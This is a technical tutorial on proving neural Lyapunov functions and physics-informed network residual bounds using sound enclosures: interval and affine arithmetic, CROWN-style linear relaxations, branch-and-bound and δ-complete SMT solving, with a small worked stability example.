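# Certifying Lyapunov Decrease and Physics-Informed Neural Network Residual Bounds with Sound Enclosures

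## Background: stability and equation-solving as claims about every point of a region

A sound enclosure is a computed range that provably contains every value a function takes on some region. Researchers use these ranges to prove statements about neural networks in two largely separate fields. Control engineers want to know that a machine steered by a neural network will return to rest from every starting state in some region. Computational scientists want to know that a network trained to solve a differential equation satisfies it, to within a stated tolerance, at every point of the domain. The two kinds of proof use different theorems but much the same computation.

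### Controllers, equilibria and falling energy

A dynamical system is a rule for how a state $x$, a list of numbers, changes with time. The rule also depends on a chosen input $a$. It is a differential equation, $\dot x = f(x, a)$, in continuous time and an update, $x_{n+1} = f(x_n, a_n)$, in discrete time.

The usual picture is the inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a motorised pivot. Its state consists of the angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the angular velocity $\omega$, and the input is the torque of the motor. Without friction,

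$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = \alpha \sin\theta + \beta a,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on gravity and on the rod. With the motor off, a small tilt grows, because $\sin\theta$ pushes in the direction of the tilt.

A controller is a function $k$ that computes the input from the state, $a = k(x)$. In a neural controller, $k$ is a neural network. Feeding its output back into the dynamics gives the closed loop, $\dot x = g(x)$ or $x_{n+1} = g(x_n)$, with $g(x) = f(x, k(x))$. An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop remains if it starts there. By convention the equilibrium is at the origin, which for the pendulum means upright and motionless.

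Lyapunov's method, which dates from the nineteenth century, can show that the pendulum recovers without simulating it from many starting positions. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere in the region, and it decreases as the closed loop runs. In discrete time, this means $V(g(x)) < V(x)$ at every state other than the equilibrium. In continuous time, it means that the rate of change of $V$ along the motion, $\nabla V(x)\cdot g(x)$, is negative at those states. *Who watches the AI watchman?*, a University of Waterloo article on the work of the mathematician Jun Liu, illustrates the idea with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there.

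Why does falling energy force convergence? Along a trajectory the values of $V$ decrease and cannot go below zero, so they level off somewhere. Suppose they levelled off at a positive height. The trajectory would then spend all its time among states bounded away from the equilibrium, and on a closed, bounded set of such states a continuous $V$ under continuous dynamics drops by at least some fixed amount per step. Enough steps would carry it below the supposed floor. So $V$ tends to zero, and only the equilibrium has $V = 0$. (The argument needs the trajectory to remain where $V$ falls, a condition that the full stability theorem handles with care.)

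The function $V$ need not be physical energy, and for the upright pendulum it can't be, because potential energy is highest in that position. Finding a suitable $V$ by hand is hard, so people started training neural networks to do it.

### A network as the solution of an equation

A partial differential equation relates the rates of change of an unknown function $u$ in several variables. The viscous Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, is a common test case:

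$$u_t + u\,u_x - \nu\,u_{xx} = 0.$$

Here $u(t,x)$ is the speed of the fluid at time $t$ and position $x$, subscripts denote derivatives, and $\nu$ is the viscosity. The middle term steepens the profile, and the last term smooths it.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a network $\hat u(t,x)$ trained to satisfy such an equation together with its initial and boundary conditions. Substituting the network into the equation leaves a remainder, the residual:

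$$R(t,x) = \hat u_t + \hat u\,\hat u_x - \nu\,\hat u_{xx}.$$

An exact solution has $R = 0$ everywhere. Software computes the derivatives of $\hat u$ by applying the chain rule through the network, so $R$ can be evaluated at any point.

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, took $\nu = 0.01/\pi$, positions from $-1$ to $1$ and times from $0$ to $1$. The fluid starts with $u(0,x) = -\sin(\pi x)$ and has speed zero at both ends. They trained a network with 3,021 parameters by minimising the sum of two averages: the mean squared mismatch at 100 initial and boundary points, and the mean of $R^2$ at 10,000 interior points, known as collocation points. The relative error against the exact solution, which is available for this problem, was $6.7\cdot 10^{-4}$. The method can therefore be very accurate, but the training loss measures $R$ only at those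 10,000 points.

### What testing leaves open

A crude example makes the gap visible. Take the candidate $\hat u(t,x) = -\sin(\pi x)$, which simply freezes the initial profile for all time. It meets the initial and boundary conditions exactly. Its residual works out to

$$R = \tfrac{\pi}{2}\sin(2\pi x) - 0.01\pi\,\sin(\pi x).$$

At the five positions $-1, -\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12, 1$, the residual never exceeds 0.032 in absolute value, and its mean square is about 0.0004. At $x = \tfrac34$ the residual is about $-1.59$. Its mean square over the whole domain is 1.23, about three thousand times the mean square at the five positions.

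Training uses many more than five positions, which narrows the gaps between samples but doesn't close them. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. Given any finite set of sample points and any other interior point, there is a smooth bump function that equals 1 at that point and vanishes, along with all its relevant derivatives, at the samples. Adding any multiple of it to $\hat u$ leaves the training loss unchanged. The researchers concede that a given network may be unable to represent the modified function, which leaves open the possibility that real networks are too inflexible to fail in this way.

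Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, study the heat equation with ordinary tanh networks at least four neurons wide. For every finite choice of sample points, they find a sequence of networks whose training loss tends to zero while the true average squared error tends to infinity. The networks approach a function that equals the initial temperature profile at time zero and is zero immediately afterwards, and their derivatives grow without bound in the transition.

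This is a worst case, and training need not produce it. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, show that milder versions occur in ordinary training. On the wave equation, a network trained in 64-bit arithmetic on a grid of 144 collocation points converged to a wrong solution, and its residual had sharp minima exactly at the grid points. The same approach succeeded with 10,201 points. They detected such failures by evaluating the loss on a much larger random test set. This is good practice and often exposes a bad network, but passing the test doesn't certify a network. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, report a case where a sizeable random test missed a network's large residual.

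Some theorems support sampling. Doumèche and colleagues prove that penalizing the size of the weights restores agreement between the sampled and true averages as the number of points grows without limit. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) contains a similar result for random points. Under a compactness assumption, which seems to exclude the exploding networks, a sampled residual that tends to zero implies convergence to the true solution. These results explain why PINNs often work, but they describe limiting behavior and give no numerical bound for a particular trained network.

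Stability claims are, if anything, more fragile. For example, the one-dimensional closed loop $\dot x = -x(x-1)^2$ on $[-2, 2]$ with $V(x) = x^2$ has $\dot V(x) = -2x^2(x-1)^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin and at $x = 1$, where it is zero. A random sample hits $x = 1$ with probability zero, so every sampled test passes. But $x = 1$ is a second equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts in $(1, 2]$, a quarter of the region, converges to it instead of the origin.

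Finitely many evaluations can prove that $V$ decreases throughout a region if we also know a bound on how fast the change in $V$ varies between states. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, use a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the change in $V$ differs between two states by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If the change in $V$ is below $-L\tau$ at a finite set of points, and every state in the region is within distance $\tau$ of one of them, then the change is negative at every state in the region.

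Covering a region this way can take a very large number of grid points. Suppose $L = 10$, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, and the change is below $-0.1$ at every grid point. Each point then covers a square of side 0.02, so the box $[-2,2]^2$ takes 40,000 points. The corresponding box for a system with six state variables would take $6.4\cdot 10^{13}$. The bound $L$ must also be proved to hold over the whole region.

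### The common form

Both problems come down to a single scalar function on a box, meaning a region given by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier, write the target as

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in B,$$

where $B$ is the box. For a discrete-time Lyapunov function, $F(x) = V(x) - V(g(x))$, the amount by which $V$ drops in one step. In continuous time, $F(x) = -\nabla V(x)\cdot g(x)$. For a PINN the requirement is $|R(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for all $x \in B$, with $x$ now standing for time and position together. That is a pair of sign conditions, $\varepsilon - R(x) \ge 0$ and $\varepsilon + R(x) \ge 0$.

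PINNs fit this form more closely than Lyapunov functions do. The Burgers domain is already a box, and the initial and boundary conditions add inequalities of the same kind on its faces. Eiras and colleagues give each condition its own tolerance. For a Lyapunov function, $F$ is zero at the equilibrium, so the strict inequality fails there however good the controller is. The natural region is also a sublevel set, the states where $V$ is below some number, and this is rarely a box. Li and colleagues handle the shape by proving that every point of a surrounding box either satisfies the required conditions or lies outside the sublevel set.

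### Sound enclosures, soundness and completeness

A sound enclosure of $F$ on $B$ is a pair of computed numbers $[\underline F, \overline F]$ such that

$$\underline F \le F(x) \le \overline F \quad \text{for every } x \in B.$$

The bounds may also be functions of $x$, one below $F$ and one above. If $\underline F > 0$, the claim $F > 0$ holds at every point of $B$, including those that were never evaluated. If $\overline F \le 0$, the claim is false. If the range straddles zero, we cannot tell from the bounds whether the claim is true.

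The definition does not require a sound enclosure to be tight. The function $x^2 - x + \tfrac12$ takes values between 0.25 and 0.5 on $[0,1]$. Bounding each term separately and adding the results gives $[-0.5, 1.5]$, which is sound but too loose to show that the function is positive. Cutting the interval into small enough pieces and bounding the function on each piece in the same way does show this.

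We therefore distinguish soundness from completeness in a verifier, a program that tries to decide such claims. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows three answers: holds, violated and unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and is right whenever it answers "violated". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) instead defines completeness as recognising every true property as true. Under either definition, soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete.

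Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier may certify a bad controller, whereas an incomplete one may waste time by failing to certify a good one.

A single pass of bounding is sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound moves towards completeness by splitting any box with an inconclusive enclosure and bounding the pieces separately. Li and colleagues call this stage of their verifier complete, but in practice it runs under a time limit and reports an inconclusive result if time runs out. Splitting also cannot help certify a claim that has no slack. In the one-dimensional system above, $F(x) = 2x^2(x-1)^2$ is zero at $x = 1$, so any sound enclosure on a box containing 1 must include zero. A sound verifier will therefore correctly fail to certify that system, however long it runs.

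*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) uses a "delta-complete" solver to search for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. The solver either correctly reports that no such state exists or returns a state that meets a slightly loosened test for a violation. A report of no violation is therefore reliable, but a returned state may be a false alarm. Chang and colleagues add the returned states to the training data, where a false alarm does no harm.

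### Early work and what followed

Most later papers start from learned Lyapunov functions published in 2018 and 2019, but there were earlier ones. *Hyperlyve* (2026), on exact stability certification for ReLU networks (networks built from the function $\max(0,x)$), cites a 2006 conference paper titled *Construction of neural network based Lyapunov functions*.

Richards and colleagues took the controller as given and trained only $V$, on a simulated inverted pendulum in discrete time. Their network makes $V$ positive away from the origin for any weights, so they only had to check the decrease condition, which they did at discrete points. Chang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2019) objected that violations of the Lyapunov conditions must be ruled out over all states, not just estimated. They trained the controller and $V$ together in continuous time, starting from 500 sampled states for the pendulum,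 and had the solver search the whole region for violations, except for a tiny ball around the origin. Their $V$ was valid out to distance 6 from the equilibrium.

Raissi and colleagues introduced the name PINN in a 2017 preprint, and the journal version followed in 2019. Eiras and colleagues published certified bounds on PINN residuals in 2024, adapting a method first built for image classifiers.

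General verification tools now cover both targets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the Lyapunov stability of neural controllers for a planar quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, although a small ReLU network replaces the aircraft's true equations of motion. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for formal proofs about neural networks, includes both a Burgers-style residual check and a Lyapunov-style controller check. Liu's group at the University of Waterloo combines the two subjects by training a physics-informed network to be the Lyapunov function, then using a logic-based program to verify that the network meets the Lyapunov conditions.

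## Interval, affine and linear enclosures

Bound propagation computes a sound enclosure by breaking the formula into elementary steps, such as sums, products and activation functions, and bounding each step's output using the bounds on its inputs. If the rule for every step is sound, so is the final enclosure. Its width depends on how much information the program keeps about the relationships between intermediate quantities.

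A closed loop with one state is small enough to work through by hand. Take $\dot x = x + u$, which runs away from the origin when $u = 0$, and the controller $u = -2\tanh x$, a network with a single neuron. With $V = x^2/2$,

$$\dot V = x\,\dot x = x^2 - 2x\tanh x.$$

The claim to prove is that $\dot V < 0$ for every $x$ in $[0.5, 1]$. It is true, since $\dot V$ falls steadily from $-0.212$ at $x = 0.5$ to $-0.523$ at $x = 1$. (The interval stops short of the origin, where the strict inequality always fails. The gradient of this $V$ is simply $x$, whereas for a neural $V$ the program has to bound the gradient as well.)

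### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces numbers by ranges. Its basic rules are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c],$$

$$[a,b]\cdot[c,d]=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\;\max(ac,ad,bc,bd)].$$

An increasing function such as tanh maps $[a,b]$ to $[\tanh a, \tanh b]$. For sine, the program also has to check whether a peak or trough lies inside the interval. Implementations round lower ends down and upper ends up, so the computed interval still contains the true range despite rounding error. According to Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Ramon Moore formalised interval arithmetic in the 1960s, and numerical analysts then neglected it for about three decades.

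In the example, $x^2$ lies in $[0.25, 1]$ and $2x\tanh x$ lies in $[0.462, 1.523]$. Subtracting gives $\dot V \in [-1.273, 0.538]$. The upper end is positive, so this enclosure does not prove that $V$ decreases.

The cause is the dependency problem. Its simplest case is $x - x$ for $x$ in $[0,1]$, where the subtraction rule gives $[0-1, 1-0] = [-1,1]$ although the answer is always zero. The rule uses only the two ranges, so it must allow for one operand being 1 while the other is 0. Similarly, the bound of 0.538 combines $x = 1$ in the first term with $x = 0.5$ in the second.

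Rewriting the formula can therefore change the enclosure. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, give the example of $(x+1)^2$ on $[-1,1]$. Evaluating it as written gives the exact range $[0,4]$, but the expanded form $x^2+2x+1$ gives $[-1,4]$. Factoring also tightens the upper bound on $\dot V$. Interval evaluation of $x(x - 2\tanh x)$ gives 0.076 instead of 0.538. The bound is still positive because the evaluation treats $x$ and $\tanh x$ inside the bracket as independent.

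Narrowing the input interval doesn't remove the relative overestimate. Stolfi and de Figueiredo evaluate $x(10-x)$ on $[3,5]$ and obtain $[15,35]$, which is five times as wide as the exact range $[21,25]$. On $[3.9,4.1]$ the result is still five times as wide as the exact range. These factors tend to multiply in a chain of operations, which is a problem for networks with many layers. The same paper gives a function whose iterates converge quickly to about 0.559, while their interval enclosures diverge.

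### Affine forms and zonotopes

Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993 to deal with the dependency problem. An affine form writes a quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns:

$$\hat x = x_0 + x_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + x_n\varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_i \in [-1,1].$$

The unknowns $\varepsilon_i$ are called noise symbols. Two quantities whose forms share a symbol vary together. An input range $[a,b]$ becomes its midpoint plus its half-width times a new symbol, and a form converts back to the interval $x_0 \pm \sum|x_i|$. Sums and constant multiples are computed term by term and are exact apart from rounding, so $\hat x - \hat x$ is zero.

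A product of two forms contains terms such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$, which an affine form cannot hold. The usual rule replaces all of them by one new symbol $\varepsilon_k$, with a coefficient large enough to cover their combined size:

$$\hat x\hat y = x_0y_0 + \sum_i (x_0y_i + y_0x_i)\,\varepsilon_i + \Big(\sum_i|x_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_i|y_i|\Big)\varepsilon_k.$$

For example, Stolfi and de Figueiredo multiply $\hat x = 30-4\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2$ by $\hat y = 20+3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_3$. Affine arithmetic gives $600+10\varepsilon_1+40\varepsilon_2+30\varepsilon_3+24\varepsilon_4$, which lies in $[496,704]$, while interval arithmetic gives $[384,864]$. The true range is $[512,675]$. The paper prints 528 for the lower end, but setting all three symbols to $-1$ gives $32\cdot16=512$. The affine enclosure is tighter mostly because the two contributions to the $\varepsilon_1$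 coefficient, $-80$ and $+90$, nearly cancel.

For any other nonlinear function, the program picks a straight line close to the function over the current range and adds a new symbol to cover the largest gap. On $[0.5,1]$ the best line for tanh misses it by at most 0.012. The stability example starts from $x = 0.75+0.25\varepsilon_1$ and proceeds as follows:

$$x^2 = 0.5625+0.375\varepsilon_1+0.0625\varepsilon_2,$$

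$$\tanh x = 0.6235+0.1497\varepsilon_1+0.0116\varepsilon_3,$$

$$\dot V = -0.3728-0.1614\varepsilon_1+0.0625\varepsilon_2-0.0175\varepsilon_3-0.0807\varepsilon_4.$$

The absolute values of the symbols' coefficients add up to 0.322, so $\dot V$ lies between $-0.695$ and $-0.051$, which proves the claim in a single evaluation.

Affine arithmetic can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) gives the example of multiplying two independent quantities in $[-5,3]$ and $[-3,1]$. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range $[-9,15]$, while affine arithmetic gives $[-13,15]$ because the quantities have no correlation to exploit and the quadratic term is large. A program can compute both enclosures and intersect them, since each contains the true values.

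Several affine forms with common symbols describe a set of joint values. This set is a zonotope, the image of a cube under a linear map followed by a shift:

$$\mathcal Z = \{c + G\beta : \beta \in [-1,1]^q\}.$$

The vector $c$ holds the centres, and row $i$ of the matrix $G$ holds the coefficients of the $i$-th quantity. In two dimensions a zonotope is a polygon symmetric about its centre. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the example $\hat x = 20-4\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_3+3\varepsilon_4$ and $\hat y = 10-2\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_4$. Here $x$ can reach 29 and $y$ can reach 14, but when $x$ is 29, $y$ is at most 12, so the corner $(29,14)$ of the bounding box lies outside the zonotope.

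A linear layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope exactly, and only the activation functions introduce error. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use this to bound $\nabla B\cdot f$, which has the same form as $\dot V$, for a neural function $B$ that separates reachable states from unsafe ones. They enclose the gradient and the dynamics in two zonotopes and bound the product over all pairs of points, one from each. This bound is sound but loses the correlation between the gradient and the dynamics at the same state. They also split the region into smaller pieces, which limits this loss.

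Polynomial zonotopes keep powers and products of the shared unknowns instead of replacing them. The enclosure then depends on which polynomial approximates each activation function. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares Taylor polynomials, which match a function at one point, with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit it across the whole range. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$ at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is $3\cdot10^7$ times wider than the true range, against 1.3 times for Chebyshev. On wide sets, raising the Taylor degree widens the enclosure, because the series converges only out to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane, which is at distance $\pi/2$ for tanh expanded at zero. The two methods give identical results for polynomial dynamics, which need no such approximation.

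### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation of a function $h$ on a box is a pair of linear functions that enclose it there:

$$A_\ell x + b_\ell \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; A_u x + b_u.$$

The lower and upper bounds of a linear enclosure may have different slopes, unlike the two edges of an affine form. For an activation function, the box is the range $[\ell,u]$ of the neuron's input, and $\ell$ and $u$ are called its pre-activation bounds.

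ReLU needs no relaxation when $\ell \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, because it is then linear. If $\ell < 0 < u$, the usual choice is

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \max(0,x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(x-\ell), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph. The tightest convex region around the graph is a triangle with two lower sides, $0$ and $x$. *Fast and Complete* (2020) contrasts this triangle, which requires a linear-programming solver, with the single lower line above, which is looser but takes much less computation to propagate. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is sound. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, takes $\alpha=1$ when $u\ge|\ell|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the graph. Later verifiers tune $\alpha$ for the bound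 being proved.

The tanh function is concave for positive inputs, so on a positive range the secant through the two endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On a negative range, the secant lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. When the range straddles zero, the upper line passes through the left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at some $d\ge0$, and the lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent at some $d\le0$. Binary search finds each $d$. If $d$ would fall outside the range, the secant replaces that line.

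On $[0.5,1]$ the secant gives $\tanh x \ge 0.1626+0.5990x$. Putting this into the factored formula,

$$x - 2\tanh x \;\le\; -0.3253-0.1979x \;\le\; -0.424.$$

Multiplying by $x$, which is at least 0.5, gives $\dot V \le -0.212$ on the whole interval at once. Intervals alone could only prove an upper bound of 0.076 on the same factored formula. The secant does better because it bounds $\tanh x$ by a linear function of $x$, so terms in $x$ can cancel before the program takes a maximum. The bound is exact because the secant meets tanh at $x=0.5$, where $\dot V$ is largest.

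Nobody wants to factor a large network by hand, so a general program also needs linear bounds for products. These are the McCormick bounds. For $x\in[\ell_x,u_x]$ and $y\in[\ell_y,u_y]$, the product $(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y)$ is never negative. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on $xy$, and the other three pairs of limits work the same way:

$$xy \ge \ell_yx+\ell_xy-\ell_x\ell_y, \qquad xy \ge u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y,$$

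$$xy \le \ell_yx+u_xy-u_x\ell_y, \qquad xy \le u_yx+\ell_xy-\ell_xu_y.$$

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is again a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper ones.

### The backward pass

CROWN combines these local bounds into one linear bound on the output in terms of the input, working backwards from the output. For an upper bound, each step starts with a weighted sum of neuron outputs that bounds the output from above. CROWN replaces each neuron's output with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs. Multiplying by the layer's weight matrix turns this into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the process repeats until only the original inputs remain.

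The last step is to maximise a linear function $a\cdot x+b$ over a box, which requires no search. At the maximum, each coordinate is at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit if it is negative. For a lower bound, these choices are reversed.

Zhang and colleagues described the procedure for ordinary layered networks, but $\dot V$ is a formula that contains a network and uses $x$ in several places. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended the backward pass to any computation graph, meaning any formula written as a set of connected elementary operations. When several operations use the same quantity, the program adds the coefficients passed back from each.

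In the original formula $x^2-2x\tanh x$, write $t=\tanh x$. An upper bound on $\dot V$ requires an upper line for $x^2$, which is $1.5x-0.5$. It also requires a lower bound for $xt$, because the coefficient $-2$ is negative. The McCormick bound built from the lower limits is $xt\ge0.4621x+0.5t-0.2311$. Now $t$ has the coefficient $-2\cdot0.5=-1$, so the program needs the lower line for tanh, the secant from before. Collecting terms,

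$$\dot V \;\le\; (1.5-0.9242-0.5990)\,x-0.2005 \;=\; -0.0232x-0.2005.$$

The maximum, at $x=0.5$, is again $-0.212$, this time without factoring. The coefficients of $x$ nearly cancel before the maximisation, which interval arithmetic prevents. The choice of McCormick bound matters, because the lower bound built from the upper limits is equally sound but gives $\dot V\le0.087$, which does not prove decrease.

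Each relaxation depends on pre-activation bounds, so the program must compute these first, typically by running the same backward pass with each intermediate neuron as the output. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total computation at order $m^2n^3$, and they bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Once the intermediate bounds are available, a single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to Li and colleagues.

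### Affine forms and linear relaxations compared

An affine form amounts to a linear function with an error band of constant height, so the upper and lower edges of the band are parallel. For a ReLU on $[-1,3]$, the band runs from $0.75x$ to $0.75(x+1)$. CROWN also bounds the ReLU between two lines, but they need not be parallel. It can keep the upper edge and replace the lower one with any line $\alpha x$, where $0 \le \alpha \le 1$.

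Fast-Lin, an earlier method for ReLU networks, is the special case of CROWN in which the two slopes are equal. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that Fast-Lin and the zonotope method DeepZ give numerically identical bounds, although their inventors derived them differently. With free slopes, Zhang and colleagues certified input changes 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did on large ReLU image classifiers, using 1.7 to 2.3 times the computing time.

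Affine arithmetic and CROWN also differ in direction. Affine arithmetic runs forwards and keeps every error term as a symbol, so one run describes all outputs together, including how they vary with one another. However, the number of symbols grows with each nonlinear operation. CROWN's backward pass starts from one output and chooses the line that bounds each activation by the sign of that activation's coefficient in the expression for that output. This suits the Lyapunov and residual problems, which each require bounds on a single scalar, but a different output needs a different set of lines.

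The methods can also be mixed. Harapanahalli and colleagues bounded a ReLU controller with CROWN and the dynamics of a four-state vehicle with intervals. This avoids linear relaxations of the equations of motion, but it loses part of the correlation between the control signal and the state, because the interval rules use only the control signal's range.

### Branch-and-bound over the inputs

Branch-and-bound keeps a list of boxes on which the claim is not yet proved. It removes one box at a time and bounds the function there. If the bound doesn't prove the claim on that box, the algorithm splits the box in half and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the claim holds on the entire original box. Li and colleagues also search for counterexamples with gradient steps, both before splitting starts and on the smaller boxes, because a single violating point disproves the claim.

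With intervals, the stability example takes two rounds of splitting. On $[0.5,0.75]$ the upper bound on $\dot V$ is 0.100, and on $[0.75,1]$ it is 0.047, so both halves fail. The four quarters have upper bounds of $-0.071$, $-0.131$, $-0.187$ and $-0.232$, so all four succeed.

On $[0.5,0.5+w]$ the interval upper bound is $(0.5+w)^2-\tanh0.5$, which exceeds the true maximum of $-0.212$ by $w+w^2$. The bound is negative only when $w$ is below about 0.18. Quarters, which have width 0.125, are therefore narrow enough, but halves, which have width 0.25, are not.

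The excess of an interval bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the input interval. For affine forms and good linear relaxations, it shrinks with the square of that width, because the error comes only from curvature. For example, de Figueiredo and Stolfi's *Affine Arithmetic* (2002) bounds $(10+x)(10-x)$ for $x$ in $[-u,u]$. The exact range has width $u^2$, the affine enclosure $2u^2$, and the interval enclosure $40u$. At $u=0.01$, the affine enclosure has width 0.0002 and the interval enclosure 0.4.

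The stability example shows the same pattern:

| Method | Upper bound on $\dot V$ over $[0.5,1]$ | Upper bound over $[0.5,0.75]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.538 | 0.100 |
| Affine forms | −0.051 | −0.167 |
| Backward pass, McCormick bound from upper limits | 0.087 | −0.126 |
| Backward pass, McCormick bound from lower limits | −0.212 | −0.212 |
| True maximum | −0.212 | −0.212 |

Halving the width cuts the affine bound's excess from 0.161 to 0.045, nearly a factor of four. Even the badly chosen McCormick bound succeeds after one split.

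With several inputs, the program must also choose which side of the box to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a sensitivity rule, which uses the linear bound $\underline a\cdot x+\underline b$ that the backward pass has just produced and cuts the side with the largest $|\underline a_i|(u_i-\ell_i)$. For a box with sides 2 and 0.5 and slopes 0.1 and 5, these products are 0.2 and 2.5, so the sensitivity rule cuts the second side, while the longest-side rule cuts the first. Neither rule is best in every case, and a poor choice slows the program down without affecting soundness.

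The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting every side into quarters gives 4 boxes in one dimension and 4,096 in six. Stolfi and de Figueiredo estimate that meeting a tolerance $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions takes on the order of $1/\delta^n$ evaluations with intervals and $1/\delta^{n/2}$ with affine forms used to full effect, which halves the exponent but still grows exponentially with $n$. For $\delta=0.01$ and $n=6$, ignoring constants, this is $10^{12}$ evaluations with intervals and $10^6$ with affine forms.

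In practice, splitting concentrates on the difficult parts of the box. To draw one curve in the plane, de Figueiredo and Stolfi repeatedly discarded cells that provably missed it. Interval arithmetic left 246 cells and affine arithmetic left 70, while the curve passes through 66. Each affine operation takes more computation than its interval counterpart, but there are fewer cells to process. Modern verifiers also bound many boxes at once, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics processor.

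A program can split the ranges of neurons instead of the inputs. A ReLU is naturally split at zero, since it is linear on either side. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends this to functions such as tanh and to operations with several inputs, which have no obvious splitting point. It precomputes the points that should give the tightest relaxations. Splitting neurons avoids splitting a high-dimensional input box, although the number of combinations of neuron ranges can still become very large. The Lyapunov and PINN problems here often have only a few inputs, which makes splitting the inputs practical.

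### Interval constraint propagation and dReal

*Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang and colleagues, uses dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers decide whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical combination of constraints. To prove $\dot V<0$ on a box, one uses the solver to search the box for a state with $\dot V\ge0$. The answer "unsat" proves that no such state exists. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) certify tanh controllers this way in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. They need a bounded region and exclude a small ball around the equilibrium.

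The underlying method is interval constraint propagation. It resembles branch-and-bound with intervals but adds a pruning step, which shrinks a box by removing parts that cannot contain a solution. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives the example $x-y^2=0$ with $x\in[1,2]$ and $y\in[0,4]$. For $y$ in $[2,4]$, interval evaluation gives $[1,2]-[4,16]=[-15,-2]$, which excludes zero, so the solver can cut $y$ down to $[0,2]$ without losing any solution. When pruning stalls, the solver splits the box and prunes the pieces.

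Pruning also settles the stability example, using three unequal slices instead of four equal quarters. The constraint is now $x^2-2x\tanh x\ge0$ on $[0.5,1]$. The interval upper bound on the left-hand side is $-0.013$ on $[0.5,0.67]$, $-0.009$ on $[0.67,0.88]$ and $-0.243$ on $[0.88,1]$. Each bound is negative, so no slice contains a solution. Pruning removes the slices in turn, and the answer is "unsat".

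Gao and colleagues prove what such a solver can guarantee. Soundness requires that pruning never remove a true solution, which ensures that "unsat" is always correct. If a box survives pruning and all its sides are shorter than a preset width, the solver stops and returns "δ-sat", short for delta-satisfiable.

Only the second answer, δ-sat, can be a false alarm. It means that the constraints have a solution after $f=0$ is loosened to $|f|\le\delta$ and $\dot V\ge0$ to $\dot V\ge-\delta$, where δ is a positive number that the user picks. So δ-sat guarantees only that $\dot V$ is at least $-\delta$ somewhere in the box.

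In the example, the largest value of $\dot V$ is $-0.212$. With $\delta=0.01$, even the loosened constraint has no solution, so a correct solver must return unsat. With $\delta=0.3$, the state $x=0.5$ satisfies the loosened constraint, so by definition both unsat and δ-sat are correct and the solver may return either. A user who sees δ-sat should evaluate $\dot V$ at the returned state, or rerun the solver with a smaller $\delta$, before concluding that the controller is bad.

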